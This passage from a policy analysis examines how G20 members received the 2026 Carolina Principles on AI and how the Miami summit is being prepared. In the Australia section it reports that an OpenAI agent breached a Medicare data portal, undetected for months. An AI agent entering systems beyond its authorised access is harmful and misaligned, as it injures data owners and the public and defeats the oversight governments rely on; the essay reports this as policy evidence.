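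The warning to developing countries is stronger. The writer argues that cheap access to foreign models may lower the cost of starting to use AI but lead to dependence later, since a country that can use a foreign cloud service may not have its own computing power, skills or industry. The June freeze on Anthropic's models gave foreign customers a recent reason to worry about such dependence. The same argument applies to Chinese cloud services, which the commentary doesn't discuss.

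A scholar's article in *Global Times* is not a government statement, but Chinese state media would be unlikely to publish and reprint an attack on a text that the leadership valued highly. China seems to have thought it could agree to the text and still criticise American motives in public, and it has not had to choose between the two.

### Canada and Australia

Canada went to Chapel Hill hoping to balance innovation with public trust and safety, and The Next Web expected it to push against the American position. Canada got about half of what it wanted in the adopted Principles. They refer to trust repeatedly, starting with the need to "build public trust to support broad, beneficial adoption", but mainly as a condition for selling and using technology, and they never mention safety.

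Canada had little AI law of its own to defend. Its government had proposed a cross-sector law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. If Canada tried again, opponents could cite III.2 and ask which gap the new bill would fill. The government could point to frontier models, as supporters of the EU's Act can.

Australia is a better test of whether a government that agreed with Washington would keep agreeing after something went wrong. In December 2025, its National AI Plan set aside earlier ideas for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and relied mainly on existing laws. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the government did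 not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The planned crackdown would depart from the approach in the 2025 plan, though it need not conflict with the Carolina Principles. Australia already had laws on privacy and computer crime, but the government learned of a breach of its own system only about three months after it happened. It could reasonably call that delay a gap under III.2. A deadline for reporting such incidents, like the 72-hour one in Illinois, would address the gap without creating a regulator or requiring approval before release.

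The case also bears on Sacks's advice to wait until people understand a product's effects. Australia waited, and the harm came from a developer's agent that the Medicare authorities had no reason to know existed. But the damage was apparently small, and the government could now write a narrower rule than it would have drafted in 2025. Supporters and opponents of light regulation can both cite such a breach as evidence, but only if officials find out about it.

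### South Korea, Japan, India and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, shows that a horizontal law can be light. Much like the EU's Act, it covers both "high-impact" uses and the labelling of AI-generated content. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. A company might therefore find the Korean law less burdensome than a strict sector rule, such as the US clearance requirement for medical software.

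Japan came closer to Washington's position. Its AI Promotion Act asks companies to cooperate with government policy and has no penalties. The act also created a headquarters, led by the prime minister, that coordinates policy but does not license models. Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, gave a reading of the Chapel Hill outcome close to the American one, describing it as a call to refrain from regulations that would hinder innovation by companies.

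India's guidelines of November 2025 concluded that existing laws could deal with most AI risks and that a separate statute was not yet needed. They also proposed a governance group to coordinate ministries and a larger role for the country's AI safety institute. India could accept the Principles without changing any of this, though an agreement that ruled out all new oversight bodies might have been awkward for India.

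The United Kingdom published the G20 Ministerial Statement on its government website on 4 September as a notice, without announcing any policy change. It already relies on regulators in each sector to oversee AI. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release. This arrangement resembles the American one. The UK will chair the G20 in 2027, which gives its position some extra weight. British officials will decide that year whether to continue the work on the Principles, revise it or let it lapse.

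### Do non-binding G20 texts change what governments do?

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto makes the best-known attempt to measure this. After each summit, its analysts pick some of the leaders' more important commitments and look for evidence that each member acted on them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 if it did nothing or did the opposite. The group averages the scores and converts the result to a percentage, with −1 as 0 percent and +1 as 100 percent.

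Since 2008, the average compliance score has been a little over 70 percent, and partial compliance contributes a good deal to that figure. Suppose that 10 of 20 members fully comply with a commitment, eight comply in part and two do nothing. The average score is 0.4, or 70 percent, although only half the members did what they had promised.

The scores also cannot show that the G20 caused members to comply. Governments tend to promise what they already intend to do, especially when any member can block a text it dislikes. Nearly every member would keep a promise to invest in basic research, for example, because nearly every member has a research budget. Governments that changed policy after signing would be better evidence, but such cases are much harder to find.

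The Carolina Principles would be difficult to score. An analyst can check whether a country set up a regulatory sandbox (II.1), but would find it much harder to check whether its officials considered "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" (III.6), since they could do so in one meeting and decide nothing. A country that passed no AI law would comply with III.2 without effort, and one that passed a strict law could argue that it had found a gap. The Toronto analysts concentrate on leaders' commitments, so they may not assess a text that only ministers have adopted.

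Borrowed wording is more promising evidence. Scholars were able to trace the OECD's definition of an AI system into EU law because the two texts share distinctive phrases. They could also look for the phrase "novel considerations" in bills, public consultations and submissions to trade talks. But a quotation might only show that officials had found a respectable source for a decision they had already made.

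Events since September give some reason to doubt that the Principles restrain governments. The EU continued its enforcement, and Australia moved towards stricter rules after a breach that affected it directly. Neither is strong evidence, because the EU had begun its enforcement before the meeting and both can claim that the text allows what they are doing. The Principles are more likely to matter in a country with no AI law and no recent scandal, where a finance or trade ministry wants a reason to oppose regulation. That effect would be hard to see from outside, because no bill would have been introduced.

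### Preparing for Miami

The G20 leaders are due to take up the Principles at their summit on 14 and 15 December. Their personal representatives met in Washington around the start of October, for the third time under the American presidency, to work on the summit's documents. Коммерсантъ covered a briefing by the Russian representative, Denis Agafonov, in *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* ("On the way to the G20 summit, everything is going to plan", 2026).

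By November, negotiators were working through a draft declaration. Карпенко (2026) reported in *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США* that Alexander Pankin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said the draft focused on the main problems of the world economy. On 4 December, Marat Berdyev, Russia's ambassador for G20 affairs, said the draft was at an advanced stage but that members still disagreed on some sections, particularly trade. РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) quoted him as saying that Russia was proposing specific solutions.

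The dispute is over American tariffs. Базанов and Костина (2026), whose newspaper had interviewed Berdyev, wrote in *Заключить контакт* that the United States in effect wanted the G20 to update the rules of world trade and legitimise Trump's tariff wars, and that other members were opposed. These accounts come from Russian officials and media, which have an interest in presenting Moscow as a mediator. But they are consistent with the failure in Asheville, where the finance chiefs also disagreed over economic language.

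Neither Pankin nor Berdyev mentioned AI in these published remarks, so the remarks don't show which verb the leaders will use for the Principles. In Osaka in 2019, the leaders "welcomed" the G20's AI principles. If they "endorse" the Carolina Principles in Miami, the United States will have a somewhat stronger text to quote. If they only "take note" of them, other governments will have signalled some reluctance. The leaders could also add a sentence on frontier risks, which Virkkunen seemed to want, but a member would have to spend time on it while the trade section was still unsettled.

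A failure to agree on trade could also hold up the AI Principles, which will probably be in the same declaration as the text on tariffs. The G20 decides by consensus, so a single unresolved section can block the whole document. The leaders might then issue a shorter text, or the United States might publish a summary in its own name. In either case, the ministers' agreement of 2 September would still stand, but without the leaders' authority.

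The guest list has caused further trouble. Besides leaving out South Africa, the United States did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to media reports that RIA Novosti relayed on 3 December. Both normally attend. Lars Brozus, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, called the American G20 presidency "disruptive" in the title of a paper published on 4 December (Brozus (2026), in *Finale in Miami*). Trump has said he would like Vladimir Putin to come, but as of early November the Kremlin had not decided whether he would.
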